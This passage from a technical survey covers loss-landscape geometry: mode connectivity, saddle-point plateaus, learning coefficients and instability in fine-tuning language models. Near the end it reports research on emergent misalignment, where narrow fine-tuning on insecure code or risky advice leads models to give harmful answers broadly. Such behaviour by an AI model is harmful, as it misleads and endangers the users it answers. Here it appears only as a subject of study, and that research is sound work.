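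The two-parameter language model from earlier sections shows that a barrier on the straight line between two minima doesn't mean every path between them has one. The points (0.5, 4.39) and (4.39, 0.5) lie on the same curve of minima, one of the model's two. Along the straight line between them, the loss rises from 0.33 to 0.60, but along the curve it stays at 0.33.

A real ridge separates (0.5, 4.39) from (−0.5, −4.39), which is on the other curve. Every path between these points crosses $u=0$ or $v=0$, where the loss is 0.69. Yet the two points make identical predictions, and flipping the signs of both weights moves the second point onto the first, so there is no longer a barrier between them. The flip jumps over the ridge without removing it from the landscape.

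Similar jumps affect the results for language models. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight lines typically fail to connect networks as trained, but often succeed once researchers account for symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave a network's predictions the same. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* to find straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models.

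Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to larger models. They paired independently trained models of the same design, then reordered and rotated parts of each network to lower the loss along the line between them. For the Pythia models, the barriers on WikiText were:

| Parameters | Straight line as trained | After alignment |
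|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

With a barrier of 6.28, the probability of the correct token is typically about 530 times lower at the worst point on the line than at the ends, compared with only 1.2 times lower for a barrier of 0.18.

Despite these results, a ridge may still have separated the models in their original positions. Some of the changes, such as rotations, can usually happen gradually without affecting the loss, so they trace out a level path. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this idea to derive explicit low-loss curves. But reordering hidden units or attention heads is a jump, like the sign flip in the two-parameter model, and a path between the original models would still have to get from one ordering to the other.

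A barrier that remains after alignment doesn't prove that there is a ridge. Li and Shen found that this barrier stayed low for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B. A ridge might separate the OLMo models, or the search might have missed a better alignment or a curved path.

### Paths between fine-tuned models

Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are usually much closer together than Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which are 1,821 units apart. In the basin experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca moved Qwen2.5-7B by at most 3.14 units, so two such runs could end at most about 6.3 units apart. The barrier estimate from the first section grows with the square of the distance, so the barrier between two fine-tuned versions should be far lower if the curvature is similar.

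Two models fine-tuned from the same start are connected by a path that goes back along one training run to the start, then along the other run to its end. If the fine-tuning loss fell steadily in both runs, the start is the highest point on this path, so the lowest path between the models rises no higher than the start. If another path stays below the start throughout, the start is not the lowest pass between the two models. The start could still have negative curvature or be a higher saddle point, and the fine-tuning loss along the path is not evidence about the pre-training loss.

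Two fine-tuning methods can also reach quite different solutions with no known ridge between them. In *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa without computing gradients. At each step, their method picks a random direction, compares the loss a short way forward and back, and moves towards the lower side. The loss slopes very little along a random direction, but each step still goes slightly downhill on average, and these small decreases add up over thousands of steps.

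Clipping the measured change in loss for each example limits how much any one example can affect a step. In runs on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, clipping raised test accuracy from 80.9% to about 83%. It also left the model with a higher loss, 0.70 instead of 0.45 at one setting.

Gollapudi and colleagues say the two results lie in distinct basins, but they don't report a barrier between them. They show that clipped training generally doesn't stop at a critical point of the ordinary loss, because clipping changes how much each example counts. The more accurate model may therefore have stopped on a slope of the ordinary loss that leads down to a less accurate model.

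### Fine-tuning and the edge of stability

Cai and colleagues found that pre-training often runs at the edge of stability. For training with random directions, the limit on the learning rate $\eta$ depends on the Hessian's trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. At the edge, $2/\eta$ lies between the trace and the trace plus twice the largest eigenvalue.

Gollapudi and colleagues first trained a small image network from random weights, and its trace rose to the expected limit of 4,000 and stayed there. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify film reviews, its trace did not settle at the expected limit. Without clipping, the trace rose briefly to about 30,000 and then fell towards zero. With clipping, the limit was 40,000, but the trace jumped as high as 1.5 million and was sometimes negative before it approached zero.

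They suspect that pre-trained models start in basins that are already flat for the fine-tuning loss. They call this result preliminary because limited computing power and unstable training made it hard to find a clear trend for RoBERTa. A pre-trained image network in the same tests also fits the explanation poorly. It didn't settle at the edge either, but its trace started near 17,500, more than three times its limit of 5,000, and fell only to about 7,500.

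A trace near zero doesn't prove that a basin is flat. The model may instead have become very confident, since the curvature with respect to a logit, $p(1-p)$, vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. Upward and downward curvature can also cancel, as at a saddle point with curvatures of 1 and −1. The negative values are more informative, because a sum of eigenvalues can be negative only if at least one eigenvalue is negative. If those estimates are accurate, RoBERTa passed through points where the fine-tuning loss curved downward in at least one direction.

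## Do saddle points explain plateaus and sudden gains in training?

A training run sometimes makes almost no visible progress for a long time and then improves quickly. Saddle points can produce this pattern in small networks that start with tiny weights, and theory can predict when each improvement will come. Saddle points may also contribute to sudden gains in large language models, but the evidence is much weaker, and several other mechanisms produce a similar pattern.

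### Two weights and a target

Suppose a model multiplies two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the product has to match a target $s$:

$$\mathcal L(u,v)=\tfrac12(s-uv)^2.$$

At the origin the gradient is zero and the curvatures are $s$ and $-s$, so the origin is a saddle. With small steps, gradient descent closely follows the equations

$$\frac{du}{dt}=v(s-uv),\qquad\frac{dv}{dt}=u(s-uv),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations. If the two weights start equal, their product $p=uv$ starts at some small value $p_0$ and follows

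$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p(s-p),\qquad p(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/p_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}.$$

While $p$ is tiny it grows exponentially, but the loss hardly changes until $p$ is a noticeable fraction of $s$. The product reaches half the target at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{p_0}-1\Big),$$

so a model learns a large target sooner than a small one.

A linear network with one hidden layer has many such targets, one for each pattern that links its inputs to its outputs. If the layers start aligned with these patterns, each pattern has its own pair of weights, and the total loss is the sum of the pairs' losses. The table shows three pairs during training, with targets 4, 2 and 1. All six weights start at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.001.

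| Step | Product for target 4 | Product for target 2 | Product for target 1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 10.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 0.000007 | 10.49 |
| 2,500 | 3.97 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 2.46 |
| 5,000 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The three products pass their halfway marks after about 1,900, 3,630 and 6,910 steps, so the loss curve looks like a staircase. On each plateau after the first, the run is close to a new saddle, a pattern researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. For example, when the first product is exactly 4 and the other four weights are zero, the gradient is zero and the most negative curvature is −2. Each saddle has a lower loss than the one before it, and the number of downward directions falls from three at the origin to two and then one.

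The staircase depends on very small initial weights. If all the weights start at 0.5, the three rises reach their halfway marks after about 340, 490 and 550 steps. The order is the same, but the rises overlap and the loss falls without a plateau.

### When does a network move from saddle to saddle?

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to networks with convolutions or attention. As described earlier, a critical point of a narrow network gives rise to critical points in a wider one. At each stage of training, the wide network behaves like a narrow one, then starts using one or a few more hidden units or attention heads.

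To move from saddle to saddle, a run must start near weights that make the network act like a narrower one, and its route away from each saddle must keep the network acting like one with only a few more units. The run doesn't have to start near a saddle. In one simulation, a linear network started with large weights that contained only a few patterns. Its loss fell at once, and the plateaus came later. Two-layer networks with the common tanh activation probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general, even from tiny weights, because their route away from a saddle doesn't meet the second requirement.

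The number of plateaus also depends on the data and the width. If all the targets in a linear network are equal, only the first plateau remains. In a simplified form of attention, adding heads shortens the plateaus, because the head with the largest random starting weights then has less of a lead over the next one. Language models have many heads, so this effect could shorten their plateaus too.

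These results on dynamics cover two-layer networks. For deep networks of rectified linear units, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) showed that the best direction for leaving the origin has one dominant pattern in each of the deeper layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

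### Attention patterns learned one at a time

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained single-block transformers with three attention heads on artificial sequences. Each token depended on the previous 12 tokens, which were divided into three consecutive groups of four. Nearer groups had more influence.

At first all three heads attended to the nearest group. Then one head moved to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different group. The researchers also trained models that could see only the last four or eight tokens. The full model's predictions first approached those of the four-token model, then those of the eight-token model, and finally the complete solution. With less training data, the model went through fewer stages.

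Two further experiments fit the saddle-point explanation well. When all the attention matrices started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model never got past the first pattern. Larger random starting values made learning faster. When the three groups were equally influential, the model learned one group first and then the other two together.

The proofs cover an idealised version of these stages. They assume a squared-error loss, independent inputs, attention that depends only on position, one relevant position per pattern, and patterns that don't overlap and differ in strength. If the heads are identical and already favour the strongest pattern, they all converge on it. Heads that differ slightly at the start follow nearly the same path, but only for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the difference. A separate theorem shows that one head can then learn the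 second pattern, but it assumes that the other heads adjust instantly. Together, these results do not provide a proof for one complete run.

Even in this theory, the plateaus differ from those of the two-weight example. If the value matrices, which determine what each head outputs, start at zero and attention starts uniform, the loss already slopes along the value matrices, so the first stage is not an escape from an exact saddle. At the next critical point, every head attends to only one position. This would require infinitely large attention scores, so a real run can approach that point but never reach it.

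### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied how this ability develops. Their model reads 31 examples, each a list of four numbers $x$ with a result $y=w\cdot x$, and has to predict the result for a new $x$. The vector $w$ changes from one sequence to the next, so memorising it doesn't help.

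The model has one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into proportions. An attention score is the product of a "query" and a "key", each computed with its own weight matrix. Many theoretical studies merge the two matrices into one. With merged matrices, the loss drops abruptly once, after a plateau whose length grows as $\ln(1/a)$, where $a$ is the size of the starting weights.

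With separate matrices, which is closer to real transformers, the gradient is zero at $2^4=16$ different solutions. Training that starts from tiny weights visits only five of them. It learns one direction per drop in the loss, starting with those along which the inputs vary most. In the main experiment, the formula for the loss at these five points gives 1.00, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and the simulated plateaus match these values well.

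The saddle at the origin is also non-strict, because each head multiplies three sets of weights, for values, keys and queries. The plateau's length is therefore roughly proportional to $1/a$, as in the networks with three layers of weights described earlier, and the plateau is much longer than with merged matrices.

Simulations with ordinary softmax attention showed the same contrast between one drop and several. But two features of real models make the plateaus less distinct. With eight input directions and larger key and query matrices (rank 4 instead of 1), only two of the eight plateaus were still conspicuous. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and the largest made the loss fall smoothly from the start. The starting weights used in practice often lie between these extremes.

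A small slope can also change the length of a plateau. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines a simplified transformer as it moves from one in-context solution to a better one. The main term in the loss is a product of two parameters, which alone would put a saddle at the origin. But small first-order terms give the loss a slope there, and they determine how long the plateau lasts.

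The two-weight example shows why such terms matter. With a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, weights that start at 0.001 take about 4,600 steps to reach 0.1. If we add $-0.01(u+v)$ to the loss, they take about 2,300. This term moves the saddle to about (−0.01, −0.01), so the run starts 11 times further from it.

### What changes inside a model during a plateau?

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines the internals of small transformers during such a delay. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The model has one layer and one head of linear attention. It was trained with Adam on 256 new sequences at every step, so the delay cannot be explained by the model memorising its training data first and generalising later.

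The model soon learned to copy the first number, but the loss then stayed high. During this plateau, the model tended to repeat the same number, and its internal representations of different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Meanwhile, the share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually, and much of this rise happened before the loss dropped.

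The researchers then tested whether attention was causing the delay. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, while multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. When they fixed the embeddings (the model's input vectors) and the attention weights at their final values and retrained the remaining layers, there was no significant plateau. Fixing the later feed-forward layer instead did not help.

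Saddle points could explain this. In the two-weight example, fixing $v$ at 1 turns the loss into $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$, a bowl with no saddle. The slow attention learning could similarly come from a product of weights inside the attention layer. But Gopalani and Hu did not measure the gradient or the curvature, so they found the bottleneck through their interventions but did not show that it is a saddle.

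Near a saddle, a network can make progress while its loss barely changes. In the three-target run, the largest product grew about 3,000-fold in the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell by only 0.1%. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) proved a similar result for networks that don't start out aligned with the data. Starting from very small weights, the network first aligns with the right patterns while its loss stays at the starting value, and the patterns grow to full strength much later. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a special start in which one layer is zero.

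Attention can also develop late without a saddle. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) studied a one-head transformer that has to detect whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. They proved that it can learn the task if the output layer takes a gradient step before the attention layer does. It fails if the attention layer first takes a single step from uniform attention and the output layer is trained afterwards. The useful signal for attention depends on what the output layer has already learned. If both layers start at zero, the loss already slopes along the output weights, so this delay does not require a saddle.

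### Other routes to a sudden gain

Many gradual changes can add up to a sharp one. Suppose an ability needs five parts of a model to work together, and the reliability of each part rises steadily from 0 to 100%. When each part is 50% reliable, all five work together only 3% of the time. At 90%, they work together 59% of the time. Most of the gain in the ability therefore comes near the end.

Induction heads could develop partly in this way. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and then repeats "Ms", the head makes "Okafor" more likely. As Yüksel and colleagues note, its circuit includes a simpler attention pattern that copies from a single position, so the head needs more than one part in place to work. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that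 in-context learning often appears abruptly, together with a drop in the loss, and this can reflect the formation of induction heads. However, Zhang, Singh and colleagues point out that the curves often look like a mix of abrupt and smooth when induction heads emerge in models trained on natural language. Such a curve could come from parts that build up gradually or from a run that passes its saddles at a distance.

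A plateau may also occur when the model crosses a flat region with no saddle nearby, such as the gradient-flat regions described earlier. Extreme attention scores can also create a flat region, because the softmax function then barely responds to changes in them. Gopalani and Hu still observed the plateau with linear attention, which has no softmax, so this saturation is not a necessary cause. Their result does not rule out other kinds of flat region.

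The size of the gradient could help tell these cases apart. Near a strict saddle, it should shrink at first and then grow exponentially, as in the earlier escape calculations. If the gradient doesn't grow this way during a plateau, a strict saddle is an unlikely explanation, although a non-strict one remains possible.

Finally, a score can jump while the loss falls smoothly. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $q^{10}$:

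| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had learned nothing for a long time. Gopalani and Hu found a mild case of this mismatch in a task where the model had to repeat the first input token. Accuracy plateaued briefly, but the loss had no noticeable plateau. But in their main task the loss itself plateaued, so scoring cannot explain it.

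### What does the local learning coefficient measure?

Singular learning theory offers another way to study stages in training. It applies to models whose loss has degenerate minima, where some curvatures are zero and the Hessian gives an incomplete picture. Its main local measure is the local learning coefficient. Take the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above it, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be their volume. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

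$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{c},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $c$ is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings have almost the same loss. At an ordinary minimum with $d$ parameters and no zero curvatures, $c=d/2$.

These three losses all have a minimum at the origin:

| Loss | Curvatures | Coefficient | How much the volume shrinks when $\varepsilon$ falls 10,000-fold |
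|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2+y^2$ | 2 and 2 | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| $x^2+y^4$ | 2 and 0 | 3/4 | 1,000-fold |
| $x^2$ | 2 and 0 | 1/2 | 100-fold |

The functions $x^2+y^4$ and $x^2$ have the same Hessian at the origin, but the first rises in every direction while the second is flat along $y$. The coefficient distinguishes them because it depends on the higher-order shape of the loss.

Researchers estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers, a 3-million-parameter language model and a 50,000-parameter model that learned to perform linear regression from examples in its prompt. They divided training into stages based on changes in the coefficient and in the models' outputs. This method can detect a change in the landscape even when the loss curve looks smooth.

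However, the coefficient cannot identify a saddle point. It is defined at a local minimum, but a saddle has points of lower loss next to it, and a model in the middle of training may be on a slope. A change in the estimate is therefore evidence that the surrounding landscape has become more or less degenerate, but it isn't enough to determine whether the model has just left a saddle point.

### Could smooth pre-training hide many small steps?

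In real pre-training the total loss usually falls smoothly, even if single abilities appear abruptly. This does not by itself rule out saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Martin and colleagues proved that in very large two-layer linear networks, where the targets are packed closely together, the separate steps merge into a continuous process. If the weights start at a scale set by a tiny number $\rho$, the network has learned almost exactly those targets that are larger than

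$$\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{2t}.$$

This threshold moves down steadily as training continues.

For example, if the worked example had thousands of targets spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of three, and the starting weights were extremely small, the loss would stay level until the model learned the largest targets, and then fall roughly as $1/t^3$. After twice that initial delay, the model would have learned the targets above one half, and about one eighth of the loss would remain. Each target would still have its own long wait and relatively quick rise, but the total loss would no longer have steps.

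A model like this is not at a saddle point during the smooth decline. At any moment, some pairs of weights are in the middle of their rise, so the gradient of the total loss isn't close to zero. Thousands of other pairs may still be near zero, each close to the saddle of its own part of the loss. So an ability could appear suddenly in a language model even while the total loss is falling smoothly.

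It is uncertain whether language models contain parts this independent. Pre-training also usually starts from larger weights than the theory assumes, and its batches are noisy. The closest evidence from real pre-training comes from the first steps. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Gopalani and Hu found that the internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel within a few steps, as in their small models. In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600. These measurements show that the internal signs of a plateau also appear in large models, but they do not connect those signs to a plateau in the loss or to the later appearance of a particular ability.

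## Does a nearby ridge affect what fine-tuning does to behaviour?

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can produce two models that behave differently, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. A ridge could magnify such differences. If pre-training left a model close to a ridge in the fine-tuning loss, a tiny difference between two runs could send them down opposite sides, into basins that might correspond to different behaviour. Fine-tuned copies of some older language models do form separate clusters, but no study discussed here shows that a ridge at the starting point causes this. A slope in the loss is enough to produce the best-known unexpected changes in behaviour.

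### What the ridge hypothesis predicts

In the two-basin example $g(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac34(y^2-1)^2$, runs that start at $y=0.001$ and $y=-0.001$ end at the minima $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The gap between them grows from 0.002 to 2, and while both runs are close to the ridge it grows by a fixed percentage per step. If fine-tuning starts on such a ridge, we should see the following:

- The distance between two almost identical runs grows exponentially at first.
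- The finished models form distinct clusters instead of a continuous range.
- There are barriers between models from different clusters, but not between models from the same cluster.
- At the start of fine-tuning, the loss has negative curvature along the line that separates the clusters.

Finding all four would be strong evidence, but most of them can occur without a ridge at the start. For example, if two runs on $g$ start on the same side, at $y=0.01$ and $y=0.011$, the gap between them grows about 37-fold and then shrinks to zero, because both runs reach the same minimum. A barrier on the straight line between two models may have a path around it. Clusters of behaviour can also come from a test that scores each answer as either right or wrong.

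All four predictions concern the fine-tuning loss, so confirming them wouldn't show that pre-training had ended on a ridge of its own loss.

### Perturbing the starting weights

The most direct test is to copy a network, change one copy slightly, and train both on the same batches in the same order. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) did this at many points during training. It measured the distance between the two trained networks, the loss barrier on the straight line between them, and the similarity of their internal representations.

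In a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, changing just one of the random initial weights produced a large barrier. The same kinds of changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and halfway through training, only a change about 10% as large as the initial weights produced a barrier. Reordering the hidden units to match the two networks did not remove the barriers, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their units.

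Neither the distance between the runs nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and the curves for perturbations of different sizes were almost identical. Near a saddle, a perturbation ten times larger should give a gap ten times larger. Perhaps, very early in training, the runs left the region where this proportionality holds, and the measurements mostly show what happened afterwards. The test also used an image classifier trained from random weights, so it doesn't directly rule out exponential divergence when a language model is fine-tuned.

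Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. This is some evidence against the ridge hypothesis, under which pre-training would leave a model in an especially sensitive place. But more pre-training did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. They also found that longer pre-training could make OLMo less stable when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics.

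### Longer pre-training and harder fine-tuning

A related problem is that longer pre-training can lower a model's scores after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points of pre-training and trained each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the models kept improving with more data. After it, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. In the same tests, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

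The saved versions of OLMo-1B came from one run, so they also differed in their learning rates. To remove this difference, the researchers pre-trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Models with more pre-training lost more of their ability to predict web text, both when random noise of a fixed size was added to their weights and when they were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

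The result for random noise points to upward curvature. If each weight receives independent noise with variance $\gamma^2$, the slope has no effect on average, and the expected rise in the loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12\gamma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. (The experiments scaled the noise to each weight's initial spread, which gives a weighted version of this sum.) Negative curvature would make the rise smaller. A growing rise therefore suggests that the walls around the model are getting steeper, which fits the rising sharpness that Kalra and colleagues measured during the pre-training of OLMo-2 7B.

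Sharper minima could also explain the larger barriers in BERT and OLMo. For two fine-tuned models a given distance apart, the barrier between them will usually be higher if each sits in a sharper minimum, even if their starting point had no negative curvature.

### Failed runs of BERT

Researchers noticed soon after BERT's release that fine-tuning its larger version on small data sets sometimes failed. With some random seeds the model learned the task, and with others it did no better than always giving the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, plotted the loss on the plane through three models: the pre-trained one, a failed one and a successful one. The failed model lay in a high-loss valley, and a barrier separated this valley from the successful model's minimum.

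The remedy suggests a cause other than a ridge, although a ridge would also produce two outcomes with a barrier between them. The usual recipe left out bias correction, which makes the Adam optimiser's first steps smaller. For the same gradients, leaving it out makes the first step about three times as large and the twelfth more than six times as large. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction, kept the learning rate small and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of 3. The table gives the mean score over 25 seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

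| Task | Usual recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Smaller steps would not normally prevent a model from falling off a ridge. On $g$, runs from $y=0.001$ and $y=-0.001$ separate just as surely with a learning rate of 0.001 as with 0.01. The large early steps probably threw some runs out of a basin that they would have stayed in with smaller steps. This isn't conclusive, because a start slightly to the good side of a ridge could give the same result. The failed models also show no sign of having reached a saddle point, because the gradients in their final layers stayed large even though those in the lower layers almost vanished.

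Fine-tuning can still be unstable. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, averaged 0.697 accuracy on one data set, with a standard deviation of 0.139 across ten seeds. On another data set, one of the ten runs identified no positive examples. Results also vary for larger models fine-tuned with small added matrices (LoRA). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed moved the results about twice as much as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited size of the test. A large spread is not evidence of clusters, though, since a single wide basin could also produce it.

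### Clusters with different strategies

The best evidence for distinct clusters comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied many copies of the smaller BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but some relied on a shortcut and answered yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. Such a copy would answer that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat".

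There was little or no barrier between two copies that both used the shortcut, or between two that both used sentence structure. The loss rose on the straight line between a copy of one kind and a copy of the other. Juneja and colleagues sorted the copies into clusters by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair. A copy's cluster predicted its use of the shortcut much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. They found similar clusters on a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

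Further training did not bring the clusters together. On the second task, models near the middle of a cluster moved closer to its centre, while some models near the edge drifted into the larger cluster. Models near the boundary behaved a little more like those on the other side, so the division was not completely sharp. This could also happen near a ridge if training stops before every run reaches the bottom of its basin.

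These results match two of the hypothesis's predictions, clusters and barriers. Whether the pre-trained BERT was itself on a ridge is a separate question, because a single valley can fork further down. Consider the loss

$$k(x,y)=2+\tfrac12(x-3)^2+\tfrac12(1-x)\,y^2+\tfrac14y^4.$$

At the starting point (0, 0) the curvatures are 1 and 1, so the loss curves upward in every direction. From there, the loss falls as $x$ increases. Once $x$ passes 1, the curvature across the valley turns negative and a ridge forms along the middle. The ridge leads to a saddle point at (3, 0), with minima on either side at (5, 2) and (5, −2).

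Two runs that start at $y=0.001$ and $y=-0.001$ first move about 17% closer together, then separate and end at different minima. The barrier on the straight line between these minima has a height of 4. Fine-tuning can therefore be sensitive to tiny differences and produce clusters separated by barriers, even when the starting point has no negative curvature.

To tell a fork from a ridge at the start, one could measure the curvature of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, along the direction from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other. This would need only one Hessian-vector product, averaged over enough data. However, each BERT run starts from slightly different weights, because the seed sets the random weights of a new output layer, so one would need to repeat the measurement for several output layers. None of the studies of clusters, failed runs and perturbations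 described here reports this measurement.

Differences between seeds do not always last. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models pre-trained from different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then rapidly diverged, and then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest never did. Agreement was better on common words than on rare ones, so an average over all tokens could hide differences in less common behaviour.

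### Following chosen directions from a saddle

If a model does start near a saddle, different ways down can lead to different solutions. Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Ridge Rider*, turned this into a search method. It starts at or near a saddle point and makes several copies of the model. Each copy follows a different eigenvector of negative curvature, and the method recalculates this direction as the copy moves. When a copy can no longer reduce the loss, the method branches again. (Parker-Holder and colleagues call these eigenvectors "ridges", but they are directions in which the loss falls, not raised ground.)

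*Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (2021) describes calculating the initial saddle directly in simple problems and otherwise searching for it by minimising the gradient norm. That search could end in one of the gradient-flat regions that Frye and colleagues described, where there is no saddle.

Starting gradient descent many times near the same saddle gives less variety, because each run turns towards the direction of most negative curvature. Suppose two directions have curvatures of −3 and −1, and the model starts 0.001 from the saddle along each. With a learning rate of 0.01, after 156 steps it is 0.1 away along the first direction but only 0.0047 away along the second. A model on a ridge with many ways down would therefore tend to fall to one of two opposite sides, and fine-tuning it with different seeds would not sample all the basins around it equally.

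In a toy decision problem with a known set of good solutions, Ridge Rider often found more than 90% of them, while gradient descent found at most half. A second experiment used images of digits whose colour predicted the label in training but was misleading in the test. An ordinary network learned the colour, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.8% in the test. A version of Ridge Rider that also trained the network's features so that the curvature agreed across two sets of training data reached 65.5% in training and 58.4% in the test.

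Ridge Rider could not rely on its starting directions for the whole route. On ordinary images of digits, it reached about 98% accuracy when it kept updating its directions, but never passed 90% when it kept the original ones. Negative curvature at the start of fine-tuning may likewise be a poor guide to the final behaviour. The networks were small, and the researchers chose starting points near a saddle, for instance by setting all the weights close to zero. The results show that one saddle can lead to different strategies, but they are not evidence that pre-trained language models start fine-tuning near one.

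### Broad changes from narrow training

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to everyday questions. Such a large change from so little training might suggest that the original model was balanced on a ridge and that the new data pushed it off.

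Emergent misalignment appears too consistently to look like a chance fall to one side of a ridge or the other. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found it in three model families and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. It appeared even when training used the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which can change the model only through one product of two vectors.

Some properties of the data do matter a great deal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. Most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. This sensitivity differs from the kind a ridge would produce, because response length is a consistent feature of the training data and changes the slope at every step,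 whereas a ridge would magnify a single tiny chance difference. Measurement can add further instability, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scores for the same answers shift substantially with the choice of judge or threshold.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked directly for alternative minima. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that learned the training data as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. They found none. The largest difference in behaviour between runs that had learned the data equally well shrank as they tested the models with more questions, as it would if it came from noise in the scores. The runs may all have ended in one basin, or in several basins with equally bad behaviour.

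In most of the experiments, misalignment simply increased as the training loss fell. The model's internal activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get harmful answers. They explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, so the pattern depends partly on what the model had already learned.

### Does the narrow solution need a ridge around it?
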